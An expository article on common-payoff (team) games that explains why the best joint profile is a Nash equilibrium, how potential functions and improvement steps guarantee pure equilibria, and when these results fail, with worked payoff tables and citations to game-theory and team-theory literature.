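# Why the best joint choice is stable in common-payoff games: potential functions and the existence of pure equilibria

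## Common-payoff games and the meaning of stability

A common-payoff game is a game in which all players receive the same payoff, which depends on their joint choice. Game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose, mostly deals with players whose interests conflict at least in part. In a common-payoff game, the players' interests don't conflict, but each player still controls only one part of the joint choice.

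Two people, Row and Column, each choose High or Low at the same time. Each gets 10 if both choose High, 5 if both choose Low, and nothing if they choose differently. In each cell of the table, the first number is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

| | Column: High | Column: Low |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: High** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: Low** | 0, 0 | 5, 5 |

The standard vocabulary comes from *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951), which defines a finite game as having a set of *players*, a finite set of *pure strategies* for each player (definite actions, such as High), and a *payoff function* for each player, which gives a number for every combination of pure strategies. A combination with one strategy for each player is a *profile*. The table has four profiles, one per cell.

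A *unilateral deviation* is a change of strategy by one player while all the others keep theirs. In the table, Row's deviations move up or down within a column and Column's move left or right within a row, so no unilateral deviation moves along the diagonal. A *Nash equilibrium*, or simply an equilibrium, is a profile from which no unilateral deviation raises the deviator's payoff. Let u_i(s) be player i's payoff at the profile s, and let (t_i, s_−i) be the profile in which i switches to t_i and everyone else plays as in s. Then s is an equilibrium if u_i(s) ≥ u_i(t_i, s_−i) for every player i and every strategy t_i.

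With four cells, checking them all takes a minute:

- (High, High) pays each player 10. Whoever switches alone gets 0, so the profile is an equilibrium.
- (High, Low) pays 0. Row could switch to Low and get 5, and Column could switch to High and get 10. Either temptation would be enough to disqualify it.
- (Low, High) fails in the same way, with the roles exchanged.
- (Low, Low) pays each player 5. Whoever switches alone gets 0, so this is an equilibrium too.

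Both players prefer (High, High) to (Low, Low), but moving from one to the other requires both to change their actions at once, and the definition of stability covers only changes by one player at a time. We consider later how players might end up at (Low, Low).

### What "stable" means

Economists often call an equilibrium stable. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, explain that this means nobody would want to reconsider if all the players announced their strategies simultaneously. They add that someone advising every player should recommend an equilibrium, because otherwise some player could do better by ignoring the advice while the others followed it. They also describe an equilibrium as a point where players who keep adjusting to one another might settle, or as an agreement that needs no outside enforcement because nobody gains by breaking it alone. (Low, Low) is stable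 in all these senses, which suggests how weak the requirement is.

Other writers require more than equilibrium for stability. Milchtaich (2023) points out in *Rooted Potential and Static Stability in Games* that an object perched on top of a rock is in equilibrium, but nobody would call it stable. His own notion of stability adds up the incentives along a series of moves. If the High/Low game starts at (Low, Low) and Row switches to High, Row loses 5. If Column then follows, Column gains 10. The sum is +5, so on balance the incentives lead away from (Low, Low). Moving from (High, High) to any other profile gives a negative sum, and only (High, High) is "globally stable" in Milchtaich's sense. He calls this kind of stability static because it depends only on the payoffs. Dynamic stability also depends on an assumed rule for how players react to their incentives, and a different rule can give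 a different result.

Nash used the word in yet another way. One of the small examples in his 1951 paper is a common-payoff game: the first player chooses a or b, the second α or β, and both get 1 at (a, α) and 0 everywhere else. The profile (b, β) is an equilibrium, since a lone deviator still gets 0, yet Nash labelled it "an example of instability". It is unstable in the sense that either player can leave it without loss, whereas a lone deviator from (Low, Low) loses 5. *Pure Nash Equilibria and Best-Response Dynamics in Random Games* (Amiet, Collevecchio and colleagues, 2019) calls an equilibrium *strict* when every unilateral deviation makes the deviator worse off. By that definition, (Low, Low) is strict and Nash's (b, β) is not.

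From here on, unless otherwise stated, "stable" means passing the announcement test with ties allowed. A profile that is stable in this sense is a Nash equilibrium.

### Equal payoffs, welfare and coordination

A game is a common-payoff game if there is a function U such that u_i(s) = U(s) for every player i and every profile s. In the High/Low game, U is 10 at (High, High), 5 at (Low, Low), and 0 at the other two profiles.

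A common-payoff game requires equal payoffs in every profile, and the prisoner's dilemma shows why this matters. Each of two players can cooperate or defect. The lecture notes *Congestion and Potential Games* give a version in which both get 3 if both cooperate and both get 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. The players' payoffs are equal when they make the same choice, but a unilateral deviation from mutual cooperation leads to one of the two profiles where their payoffs differ. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium.

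*Welfare* is the sum of all the players' payoffs, and an *optimum* is a profile that maximises it. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is an optimum, with welfare of 6, compared with 4 when one player defects and 2 when both do, so a profile can be best for the group and still be unstable. In a common-payoff game with n players, welfare is n × U(s), so maximising welfare is the same as maximising U. Nobody has to weigh one player's gain against another's loss, because every player ranks the profiles in the same order.

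These games have several names. The lecture notes call them identical-interest games. Control engineers, who tend to minimise costs where economists maximise payoffs, speak of teams. *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals?* (2025) describes the "classic team game" as one whose members all have the same cost function.

People use "coordination game" for different things. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) uses "pure coordination game" as another name for a common-payoff game. Its example has two drivers who meet head-on on a narrow road. If both swerve to their own left, or both to their own right, they pass and each gets 1; otherwise they collide and each gets 0. Many economists use "coordination game" more loosely, for any game in which players do better by matching each other's choices. This includes the battle of the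 sexes, in which a couple want to spend the evening together but one prefers a prize fight and the other the ballet. Their payoffs are 2 and 1 at one event, 1 and 2 at the other, and 0 each if they go separately, so both gain by coordinating, but they don't get the same payoff when they do.

Conversely, a common-payoff game need not reward matching. In one three-by-three example in *Congestion and Potential Games*, the common payoff ranges from −1 to 9, and there is no sense in which one player's strategies "match" the other's. Below, "coordination game" always means a game whose players receive identical payoffs, whether or not they gain by acting alike. In the network coordination games discussed later, the two players on each link receive identical payoffs from that link.

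### Why a pure equilibrium is not to be taken for granted

The High/Low game has two equilibria in pure strategies, but many games have none. One example is matching pennies, in which two players each lay down a coin, heads or tails up. Row wins if the coins match, and Column wins if they differ.

| | Column: Heads | Column: Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Row: Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

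In every cell one player loses, and that player can win by turning their coin over. From (Heads, Heads), Column switches to Tails, then Row switches to Tails, then Column switches back to Heads, and then Row does too, which returns them to (Heads, Heads).

This can happen even when the players' interests are not exactly opposed. The first example in Nash's 1951 paper has the same kind of loop, although its payoffs sum to 2 at one profile, −1 at another and 0 at the remaining two.

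The usual remedy is to let players randomise. A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies, and players who use mixed strategies care about their expected payoff. If both players in matching pennies toss their coins fairly, each has an expected payoff of 0, and neither can raise it by changing strategy alone. So the game has an equilibrium, but not a *pure equilibrium*, which is one where every player uses a pure strategy. Nash (1950) proved in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies.

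Nash's 1951 version of the proof shows why the theorem guarantees only that an equilibrium in mixed strategies exists. The proof defines a rule for adjusting any profile of mixed strategies. For each player, the rule adds weight to every pure strategy that would earn more than the player's current mixture, in proportion to how much more, and then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Because the rule is continuous, L. E. J. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one profile that it leaves unchanged. In such a profile, each player's mixture contains some pure strategy that earns no more than the mixture as a whole, so that strategy gets no extra weight. If any other strategy gained weight, the rescaling would shrink the first strategy's share and change the profile. So no strategy gets extra weight, which means that no player can earn more by switching.

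The argument does not show where the unchanged profile is. It might be at a corner of the space of mixtures, where everyone plays a definite action, or in the middle, as in matching pennies. Brouwer's theorem also applies only to a space without gaps, so the same proof does not work for the finite list of pure profiles.

It would be convenient to avoid mixed strategies, because people disagree about how to interpret them. Amiet and colleagues mention that Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein could not agree on the subject, so they signed some paragraphs about it separately in their well-known textbook.

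We can estimate how often games lack a pure equilibrium by drawing their payoffs at random. Suppose that two players have m strategies each, and draw every payoff independently from the same continuous distribution, so that ties have probability zero. A given cell is an equilibrium if Row's payoff there is the largest of the m in its column and Column's is the largest of the m in its row, which happens with probability 1/m². There are m² cells, so the expected number of pure equilibria is exactly 1, however large the game. Amiet and colleagues cite a 1968 result that the chance of at least one tends to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as m grows, so more than a third of large random games have none. *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game* (2025) notes that the number of pure equilibria approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1 as either the number of players or the number of strategies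 grows. In two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the chance of a pure equilibrium falls towards zero as m grows.

Now suppose both players receive the same random number in each cell. A cell is an equilibrium if its number is the largest of the 2m − 1 numbers in its row and column, which has probability 1/(2m − 1). The expected number of pure equilibria is then m²/(2m − 1), or roughly m/2, which grows without limit. A theorem of Yosef Rinott and Marco Scarsini, summarised by Amiet and colleagues, covers the cases in between, assuming jointly normal payoffs. As games get larger, the number of pure equilibria tends to zero if the players' payoffs at a profile are negatively correlated and grows without limit if they are positively correlated. These results describe typical games, but a short proof shows that every finite common-payoff game has a pure equilibrium.

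### Where the idea comes from

The study of shared payoffs developed in the economics of organisations. In *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, Marschak (1955) aimed to analyse organisations scientifically, using the theory of the firm, statistics, game theory and the theory of communication. He thought the task too big to tackle at once, so he started with "a particularly simple form of organization which we call a team". He and Roy Radner developed the theory into a book, *Economic Theory of Teams*, in 1972. The philosopher David Lewis also started from games of pure coordination in his account of social conventions, *Convention* (1969).

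Teams were hard to analyze because of information. Radner (2018), in a dictionary of economics, defines the members of a team as having common interests and beliefs but controlling different decisions, and possibly knowing different things when they decide. A strategy is then a complete rule for what to observe, what to tell the others, and what to do given what one has learned. With such strategies, and expected payoff as U, a team is still a common-payoff game. Team theorists looked for good rules and rarely discussed whether members would follow them because, as Groves (1973) remarked in *Incentives in Teams*, there is no incentive problem where there is no conflict of interest.

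Groves asked how an employer could get people with their own interests to behave like a team. One familiar scheme he considered pays each employee a fixed salary plus a share of the organisation's payoff. The employees' payoffs may differ a great deal, but each rises exactly when the organisation's does, so the equilibria are those of a common-payoff game.

Also in 1973, Robert Rosenthal described congestion games, in which the cost of using a road or another resource depends only on how many players use it, and proved that they always have a pure equilibrium. Drivers do not share a payoff, but a single function still tracks all their incentives. In 1996 Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley developed a general theory of such functions, which they called *potentials*. A potential is a single function of the profile whose change under any unilateral deviation equals the deviator's change in payoff.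 In a common-payoff game U itself is a potential, so Marschak's teams are the simplest case of a much wider class of games. The next question is what follows from shared payoffs alone when the players cannot talk to each other and have no particular reason to expect the best outcome.

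## Why the best profile is an equilibrium

Let U be the common payoff, and suppose that:

1. U has a maximum. Some profile s* satisfies U(s*) ≥ U(s) for every profile s in the domain, meaning the set of profiles under comparison.
2. Any unilateral deviation from s* leads to another profile in the domain.
3. The deviator's payoff, before and after the deviation, is U.

Suppose player i switches from their part of s* to some other strategy t_i. The new profile, (t_i, s*_−i), is in the domain by premise 2, so premise 1 gives U(t_i, s*_−i) ≤ U(s*). By premise 3, these are i's payoffs after and before switching, so switching doesn't increase i's payoff. Since this holds for every player and every strategy, s* is an equilibrium. In the High/Low game, 10 is the largest number in the table, so it is also the largest in its row and its column.

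*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) traces the result to Marschak and Radner's 1972 book and calls it an "obvious point". It is obvious partly because the premises are much stronger than the conclusion needs. Ten players with three strategies each have 59,049 profiles, and U(s*) is at least as large as U at every one of them. For s* to be an equilibrium, U(s*) only has to be at least as large as U at the 20 profiles that differ from s* in one player's strategy. A profile can therefore be an equilibrium even if another profile has a higher payoff.

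### When there is no best profile

In a finite game, U takes finitely many values, so one of them is the largest. With infinitely many profiles, there may be no largest value. The usual guarantee is the extreme value theorem, which says that a continuous function on a compact set reaches a maximum. For sets of numbers or vectors, compact means closed and bounded, so it's enough that each player chooses from a set like the interval from 0 to 1, endpoints included, and that small changes in the profile make only small changes in U.

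Suppose two players name non-negative whole numbers x and y, and each gets 1 − 1/(1 + x + y). The payoff approaches 1 as the numbers grow but never reaches it, so it has no maximum. In any profile, either player could do better by naming a larger number, so there is no equilibrium.

The possible gains shrink as x + y grows, though. At the profile (x, y), nobody can gain as much as 1/(1 + x + y) by deviating, because the payoff never reaches 1. If x + y is at least 99, the most anyone can gain is less than 0.01. An *approximate equilibrium* with tolerance ε is a profile from which no unilateral deviation gains more than ε, and this game has one for every positive ε. Monderer and Shapley proved the same for every game with a potential and bounded payoffs. To prove it for a common payoff, we can choose a profile where U is within ε of its least upper bound, so no deviation can gain more than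 ε.

A maximum can also be missing because U jumps. Suppose that each player names a number from 0 to 1 and that both receive the average, except that they get nothing if both name exactly 1. A player facing a 1 wants to get as close to 1 as possible without reaching it, and so has no best choice. A player facing anything less than 1 wants to name 1, which leaves the other player with no best choice. Voorneveld (1996), in *Equilibria and Approximate Equilibria in Infinite Potential Games*, notes that a maximum exists on a compact set if the function is upper semicontinuous, which means that it can jump up at a point but not down.

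If U has no upper bound, there may not even be an approximate equilibrium. For example, if a single player names a whole number x and receives x, the player can always gain any amount by naming a larger number. For such cases, Voorneveld uses a weaker condition, which requires that each player either cannot gain more than ε or already receives at least some satisfactory amount k. For every ε and k, every common-payoff game has a profile that meets this condition, since an unbounded U reaches k at some profile and every player receives it there. A game that has a potential but no shared payoff may have no such profile. In an example that Voorneveld takes from Henk Norde and Stef Tijs, two players name whole numbers i and j and receive i − j and j − i. The function i + j is a potential, but at every profile at least one player receives zero or less and could gain without limit, so no profile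 meets the condition for any positive k.

Any profile that maximizes U is an equilibrium, but a game can have equilibria even if U has no maximum. For example, if two players each name a whole number and both receive the smaller one as their payoff, U has no maximum, yet every profile in which they name the same number is an equilibrium.

### Deviations outside the comparison

Premise 2 fails when whoever picks s* compares only some of the profiles the players can reach. Emmons and colleagues describe two self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers. The common payoff is 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if both go to the same group. A programmer who compares only the profiles in which both taxis do the same thing finds a maximum of 1, but either taxi could raise the payoff to 2 by switching groups alone.

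The best profile is still an equilibrium when the joint choice is limited, as long as the limits also apply to the player who deviates. For example, two departments that share a budget of 10 can't choose their spending independently, since what one can afford depends on what the other spends. But if neither can exceed the shared budget, any deviation by one department leads to another affordable profile, which the planner has already found to be no better than s*.

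### Shared payoffs with different beliefs

Premise 3 looks like the definition of a common-payoff game, but it can fail in a game whose players always end up with equal payoffs. Yildiz (2024), in *Potential Games*, a set of lecture slides, gives an example. Row and Column each choose a or b. In one state of the world both get 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't, and in the other state both get 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. Neither observes the state. Row is certain that matching pays, and Column is certain that it doesn't. Their expected payoffs are:

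| | Column: a | Column: b |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: a** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Row: b** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

This is matching pennies with 0 in place of −1, and it has no pure equilibrium. The players always get the same amount, but each decides based on what they expect, and they expect different things.

The players don't need to be certain for the example to work. Let p be the probability a player assigns to the state in which matching pays. That player expects p from matching and 1 − p from mismatching, so they want to match if p is above ½. If Row's p is 0.9 and Column's is 0.6, they disagree about the odds but both want to match, and both matching profiles are equilibria. If Row's is 0.51 and Column's is 0.49, no pure equilibrium exists. Nobody can gain more than 0.02 by deviating, though, so every profile is an approximate equilibrium with a tolerance of 0.02. If both players' p is exactly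 ½, every profile is an equilibrium because each gives both players an expected payoff of ½, as *Incomplete Information Robustness* (2025) points out.

So Radner had good reason to require common beliefs as well as common interests in his definition of a team. Basar (1985), in *An Equilibrium Theory for Multiperson Decision Making with Multiple Probabilistic Models*, concludes more generally that when members assign different probabilities to events, their single objective gives each member a different expected cost, and the team problem becomes a game with partly conflicting interests. He adds that with common probabilities the team's best solution is the same whether the members choose as equals or one leads and the other follows, though the order can matter when their probabilities differ.

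Small differences between players' costs or beliefs don't always upset an equilibrium. *Binary Signaling under Subjective Priors and Costs as a Game* (Sarıtaş, Gezici and Yüksel, 2018) studies a transmitter who signals to a receiver which of two hypotheses is true. When their costs and beliefs are identical and then perturbed slightly, the Nash equilibrium is robust, but the equilibrium in which the transmitter commits to a policy first is not.

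If the players have the same beliefs about the state, the proof still works when the state is uncertain. The expected value of U is then the same function of the profile for every player, so it can replace U in every premise.

### Why randomising cannot beat the best pure profile

So far the domain might contain only pure profiles. If players may also use mixed strategies, the best pure profile might in principle stop being the best. It doesn't, because a mixed profile's expected payoff is an average of the payoffs at pure profiles. If σ_j(s_j) is the probability with which player j plays s_j, then

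EU(σ) = Σ_s σ_1(s_1) × … × σ_n(s_n) × U(s),

where the sum runs over all pure profiles s. The products are the probabilities of the various profiles, so they add up to 1, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it. The pure optimum therefore remains an optimum among mixed profiles, and by the original proof no player gains by deviating from it to a mixture. In the High/Low game, if both players toss fair coins, each of the four cells has probability ¼, and the expected payoff is (10 + 0 + 0 + 5)/4 = 3.75.

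We can also get from any mixed profile to a pure one that is at least as good, by replacing the mixtures one at a time. Hold everyone else's strategy fixed. Player i's expected payoff is an average over i's pure strategies, so at least one of them does as well as the mixture. When Column tosses a coin, Row gets 5 from High and 2.5 from Low, so Row should play High. Column then gets 10 from High and 0 from Low, so Column should play High too, and the payoff has risen from 3.75 to 5 to 10. (In other games this procedure can stop short of the optimum.)

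Shared randomness doesn't help either. If the players could coordinate on a shared random signal, they could produce any probability distribution over profiles, including ones that independent mixing can't, but the expected payoff would still be an average of values of U. *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (Yüksel and Saldi, 2016) proves a version of this for teams whose members observe different things. Common randomness from outside the problem doesn't improve performance when members can't affect one another's information, and private randomness doesn't improve it even when they can.

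### Coalitions and ties

At an optimum s* of a common-payoff game, no group of players can gain by changing strategies together, just as no single player can gain alone. Any joint change leads to another profile, where every player receives a payoff U no higher than U(s*). Payments within the group can't help, because a group of k players has k × U to divide, and that total is also highest at s*.

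Many equilibria fail this test, including mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma and (Low, Low) in the High/Low game. In a common-payoff game, the optima are the only profiles from which no group can gain, because the players can all move together from any other profile to a better one.

This kind of stability doesn't require the players' payoffs to be equal everywhere, only that the players agree about what is best. Aumann and Sorin (1989), in *Cooperation and Bounded Recall*, say that a two-person game has *common interests* if one pair of payoffs is better for both players than every other pair. The best pair could be 10 for Row and 7 for Column, and the players could rank the other pairs differently. A profile with the best pair is an equilibrium, and neither player can gain even if both change strategies together, because any change leads to the same pair or to one that is worse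 for both. The battle of the sexes has no pair that is best for both players.

An optimum need not be strict, because a player who deviates alone might get the same payoff. For example, if U depends only on what Row does, Column can leave any optimum without loss. An optimum is strict exactly when no other optimum differs from it in only one player's strategy. A unique optimum, such as (High, High), is therefore always strict. Several optima can all be strict if any two of them differ in more than one player's strategy, as with the two drivers on a narrow road. An optimum in which someone randomises is never strict, because each action that player uses with positive probability must do as well as the mixture.

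### Teams whose members know different things

Marschak and Radner were mostly interested in teams whose members have different information. Suppose Row and Column plan to meet at the park or at a café and can't contact each other. Meeting at the park is worth 12 to each of them if it's sunny and 2 if it rains. Meeting at the café is worth 6 in any weather, and missing each other is worth 0. Sun and rain are equally likely. Row sees the weather before setting out, but Column doesn't.

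Row's strategy is now a rule that gives a destination for each kind of weather, and there are four such rules. Column, who does not see the weather, has two strategies. The table gives the expected common payoff.

| Row's rule | Column: Park | Column: Café |
|---|---|---|
| **Park in any weather** | 7 | 0 |
| **Park in sun, café in rain** | 6 | 3 |
| **Café in sun, park in rain** | 1 | 3 |
| **Café in any weather** | 0 | 6 |

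The best set of rules sends both to the park in any weather, and the same proof applies to it. If it rains, Row may wish both were going to the café, but going there alone is worth 0, while getting wet with Column is worth 2. They could average 9 if both could see the weather, but 9 is not the relevant comparison because no set of rules available to them achieves it. *Influence Diagrams for Team Decision Analysis* describes a team with common beliefs and preferences as a single rational individual with imperfect recall. In the example, this person checks the weather, makes Row's decision, and then forgets the weather before making Column's.

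Control engineers call a set of rules *person-by-person optimal* if no member can improve the team's result by changing only their own rule. Yüksel and Saldi treat this as a synonym for Nash equilibrium. They call a set of rules *team-optimal* if no other set gives the team a better result. Team-optimal rules are always person-by-person optimal, but the converse can fail. For example, sending both to the café in any weather is person-by-person optimal but worth only 6.

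If there are finitely many possible observations and actions, there are finitely many rules, so a best set of rules exists. If there are infinitely many possible observations, each rule is a function on an infinite set, and existence is harder to prove. *On the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2014) proves it for teams in which no member's action affects what another sees, assuming a continuous, bounded cost, compact sets of actions, and a technical condition on how the members' observations depend on the state. Evstigneev, Vanaei and Zhitlukhin (2025), in *Team Problems and Stochastic Programming*, prove it for teams that also face resource limits, where one member's options may depend on what earlier members did. They assume a concave, continuous objective, closed, bounded and convex sets of decisions, and some slack in the constraints.

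### When a person-by-person optimum is the best

Radner proved in 1962 that the converse holds for some teams, so checking one member at a time is enough to identify the optimum. The main conditions are that U is concave and differentiable in the members' actions. Concave means that the value of U halfway between two joint actions is at least the average of its values at those two, and the same is true at other points between them if the average is weighted to match. The actions must therefore be numbers or vectors, such as quantities to produce, rather than a choice between a park and a café.

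To see why it works, leave information aside at first. A differentiable concave function never rises above its tangent plane. So for any joint actions a and b,

U(b) ≤ U(a) + Σ_i (∂U/∂a_i) × (b_i − a_i),

with the derivatives taken at a. Suppose that a is person-by-person optimal and that nobody's action is at the edge of its permitted range. Then each derivative is zero, since otherwise somebody could gain by moving slightly up or down. The whole sum vanishes, leaving U(b) ≤ U(a) for every b. At the edge of a range a derivative needn't be zero, but it must point out of the range, so its term in the sum is zero or negative and the conclusion stands.

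When members act on what they observe, the argument needs one more step. Member i's derivative now has to be zero on average, given what i observes. When i compares two rules, the difference between the actions they prescribe depends only on that same observation. So for each observation, the difference is multiplied by an average of zero, and every term of the sum is again zero. This step requires the relevant averages to exist and be finite. Radner ensured this with a condition that Krainak and colleagues later relaxed. *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) describes Radner's condition as too restrictive for some applications. If U is strictly concave, the optimal set of rules is also unique.

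Yildiz states a related result about correlated equilibria, in which a mediator picks a profile at random and tells each player only their own part, and no player gains by disobeying. If U is concave and continuously differentiable and each player's strategy set is convex, the mediator picks only profiles that maximize U.

Groves and Radner (1972), in *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, used the converse to calculate optimal rules for a group of factory managers and a resource manager. Each factory manager knows the conditions in their own factory, and the resource manager knows the total supply. The payoff is a weighted sum of the factories' outputs, which they assume is a concave quadratic function. They required each member's action to be best given what that member knows and expects the others to do. These conditions have only one joint solution, which is the optimum. Without communication,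 each factory manager responds only to local conditions, and the resource manager divides the supply in fixed proportions. Groves and Radner left incentives aside and suggested imagining each manager as a computer that an engineer programs for the good of the whole system. They also found that no single price for all the factories would make the optimal decisions maximise their profits, so a manager whose own payoff was profit could have a reason to deviate.

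Radner's converse requires the payoff to be concave in all the actions jointly. In the High/Low game with mixed strategies, each player's action is the probability of playing High. The expected payoff is smooth and is linear, hence concave, in each player's probability separately. But it is 5 when both probabilities are 0, 10 when both are 1, and only 3.75 halfway between, where joint concavity would require at least 7.5. So (Low, Low) can be an equilibrium without being the best profile.

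When one member's action affects what another observes, members have a reason to use their actions as signals. The expected payoff may then also fail to be concave in the rules, even if it is concave in the actions. Yüksel and Saldi discuss special cases where the converse still holds, including some teams in which any member whose information depends on another's action also knows everything the other knew.

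Without smoothness, the converse can fail badly. Suppose two players choose x and y between 0 and 1, and both receive U = min(x, y), as when two people each make half of a device that is only as good as its worse half. This U is concave, and its unique maximum is at (1, 1). Yet at (0.3, 0.3) neither player can gain by changing alone, since raising x while y stays at 0.3 leaves the minimum at 0.3, and lowering x reduces it. The same is true of every profile with x = y, including (0, 0). If both players raise their numbers by 0.1, each receives 0.1 more, though neither change alone would have helped. This can't happen with a differentiable payoff, because the effect of a small joint change is approximately the sum of the effects of the individual changes. But min(x, y) is not differentiable along the line x = y, where all the equilibria lie.

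Smoothing the crease restores Radner's result. For large k, the function −(1/k) × log(e^(−kx) + e^(−ky)) is a smooth, concave approximation to min(x, y). It always increases when either player raises their number, so (1, 1) becomes the only equilibrium. But from any profile with x = y, a player acting alone can gain at most (log 2)/k. With k = 100 that is about 0.007, so players who ignore gains smaller than 0.01 might stay at (0, 0).

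## Improvement steps and why they end

A second proof can start from any pure profile, so it doesn't require finding the best one first, as the proof in the last section does. From that starting profile, the players of a finite common-payoff game change their strategies one at a time, each moving only if the change raises their own payoff. Such a move is an *improvement step*. Since everyone's payoff is U, every improvement step raises U, so play can never return to a profile it has left. There are only finitely many profiles, so the steps must end, and they can end only at a profile where no player has an improvement step left.

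The pure equilibria of a common-payoff game are exactly the pure profiles at which no single player can raise U by switching to another pure strategy. Checking pure strategies is enough because a mixed deviation yields an average of the payoffs from pure deviations, so it can't raise U if none of them does.

A game has the *finite improvement property* if every sequence of improvement steps ends. In a common-payoff game each step reaches a higher value of U, so the number of steps is at most the number of different values U takes, minus one. Yildiz gives a similar bound for any finite game with a potential: a sequence of improvement steps can't contain more profiles than the game has. (The property in fact holds exactly when some function of the profile rises at every improvement step, a weaker kind of potential that the next section defines.)

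Milchtaich, in *Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games*, represents a game as a graph, with a point for each profile and an arrow for each improvement step. Pure equilibria are the points that no arrow leaves, and the finite improvement property means that the arrows never form a loop. In matching pennies the four arrows form a single loop, so it has no pure equilibrium. Some other games have loops but also a route from every profile to an equilibrium, so whether the players reach one depends on who moves when. In a common-payoff game every route leads to an equilibrium, provided that a player who could gain eventually gets a turn. Heinrich, Jang and Mungo (2023), in *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games*, note that in potential games the order of play is essentially irrelevant to whether play converges, though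 it can still determine which equilibrium the players reach.

### The order of moves

In this game both players receive the number in the cell.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **Middle** | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 6 | 9 |

The pure equilibria are the cells worth 3 and 9, each the largest number in its row and column. Suppose play starts at (Middle, Left), worth 2. If Row moves first, its only improving move is to Top, which is worth 3. Column would then get 1 or 0 by leaving Left, and Row would get 2 or 0 by leaving Top, so play stops at (Top, Left).

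If Column moves first instead, Column's best reply to Middle is Centre, worth 5. Row then moves to Bottom for 6, and Column moves to Right for 9. The starting point and the rule are the same, but the players end up with three times as much because Column moved first.

An improvement step doesn't have to be the best one available. From the 2, Column could also move to Right, worth 4, and Row could then move to the 9. Here the smaller gain leads to the optimum in two steps, while the larger one takes three. The longest route in the table has five steps, from the 0 at the bottom left through 2, 4, 5 and 6 to 9. The table contains eight different numbers, so the general bound is seven steps.

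If players take turns and always choose their best reply, the starting cell and the first mover together determine the result. When Row moves first, the starting row doesn't matter because Row's best reply depends only on the column. A start in Left leads to 3, and a start in Centre or Right leads to 9. When Column moves first, a start in Top leads to 3 and any other start leads to 9. Either way, three of the nine starting cells lead to the worse equilibrium, which players can't leave through improvement steps but can leave through occasional random moves.

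### How the steps can fail to end

The proof allows only one player to move at a time. If two players move at once, each may choose a strategy that would have helped if the other had not moved. In the High/Low game, suppose play is at (High, Low), where the payoff is 0. Row switches to Low to match Column, while Column switches to High to match Row. They still don't match, so both switch again, and this can continue forever.

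Bosshard (2016), in *General Revision Protocols in Best Response Algorithms for Potential Games*, points out that the usual convergence result implicitly assumes that players take turns. In his example, two players, Row and Column, both get 0 at (a, a), 2 at (a, b), 3 at (b, a) and 1 at (b, b). If they start at (a, a) and move at the same time, Row switches to b expecting 3, Column switches to b expecting 2, and both get 1. Each then has a reason to switch back to a, and if both do, they return to (a, a) and get 0. If only one of them had moved at the start, they would have reached an equilibrium.

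Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025) proved in *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* that such a cycle is the usual result in large two-player games whose potential is drawn at random. Row's reply in one round depends only on Column's strategy in the round before, which depended only on Row's strategy in the round before that. Simultaneous play therefore consists of two separate, interleaved sequences of alternating replies. The potential rises along each sequence until the sequence settles at an equilibrium, but in a game with many equilibria the two sequences usually settle at different ones. The players then alternate between two profiles, each combining Row's strategy from one equilibrium with Column's strategy from the other. If the players have enough strategies, play enters such a cycle within 16 rounds with probability at least 99%.

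With three players, each reply depends on what the other two did, so play doesn't split up in this way. In simulations with three or four players and 50 strategies each, Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues found that simultaneous replies usually reached a pure equilibrium, but they have no proof for these cases. They also note that a small random disturbance to each reply would break the two-player cycle.

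Each move must also strictly raise the payoff, or the process may never end. Suppose that A, B and C each hold a card that is black on one side and white on the other. All three get 1 if A and C show the same colour and B shows the other, and 0 otherwise. They start with all cards black and take turns in the order A, B, C. The payoff stays at 0 whether or not A flips their card, so both choices are equally good replies. If A flips, B faces the same kind of tie and may flip too, and then so may C. All the cards are now white, and three more such flips make them all black again.

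Each player in this cycle always chooses a best reply, yet no profile they visit is an equilibrium. When it's A's turn, B could raise the payoff to 1 by moving immediately. But A moves first, which removes B's opportunity and creates one for C. B's move then removes C's. If players stay put whenever they can't gain, A leaves the first card black, B turns theirs over, and everyone gets 1. Milchtaich notes that when players can also move between equally good replies, play can stop only at a strict equilibrium.

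In a game with infinitely many profiles, even strict improvements can go on forever. Suppose two players each choose a number from 0 to 1 and both receive the sum. Row starts at 0 and moves to 1/4, then 3/8, then 7/16, with each step half as long as the one before. Every step is an improvement, but Row never reaches 1/2, and the only equilibrium has both players at 1.

Choosing the best reply every time avoids this failure but doesn't guarantee that the steps end. Suppose Row chooses x and Column chooses y, both between −1 and 1, and each player receives xy − x² − y². Each player's best reply is half the other's number. From (1, 1), Row moves to 1/2, Column to 1/4, Row to 1/8, and so on. The choices approach (0, 0), which is the only equilibrium and also the optimum, but never reach it. The gains are 1/4, 9/16, 9/64, 9/256 and so on. From the third onwards, each gain is a quarter of the one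 before.

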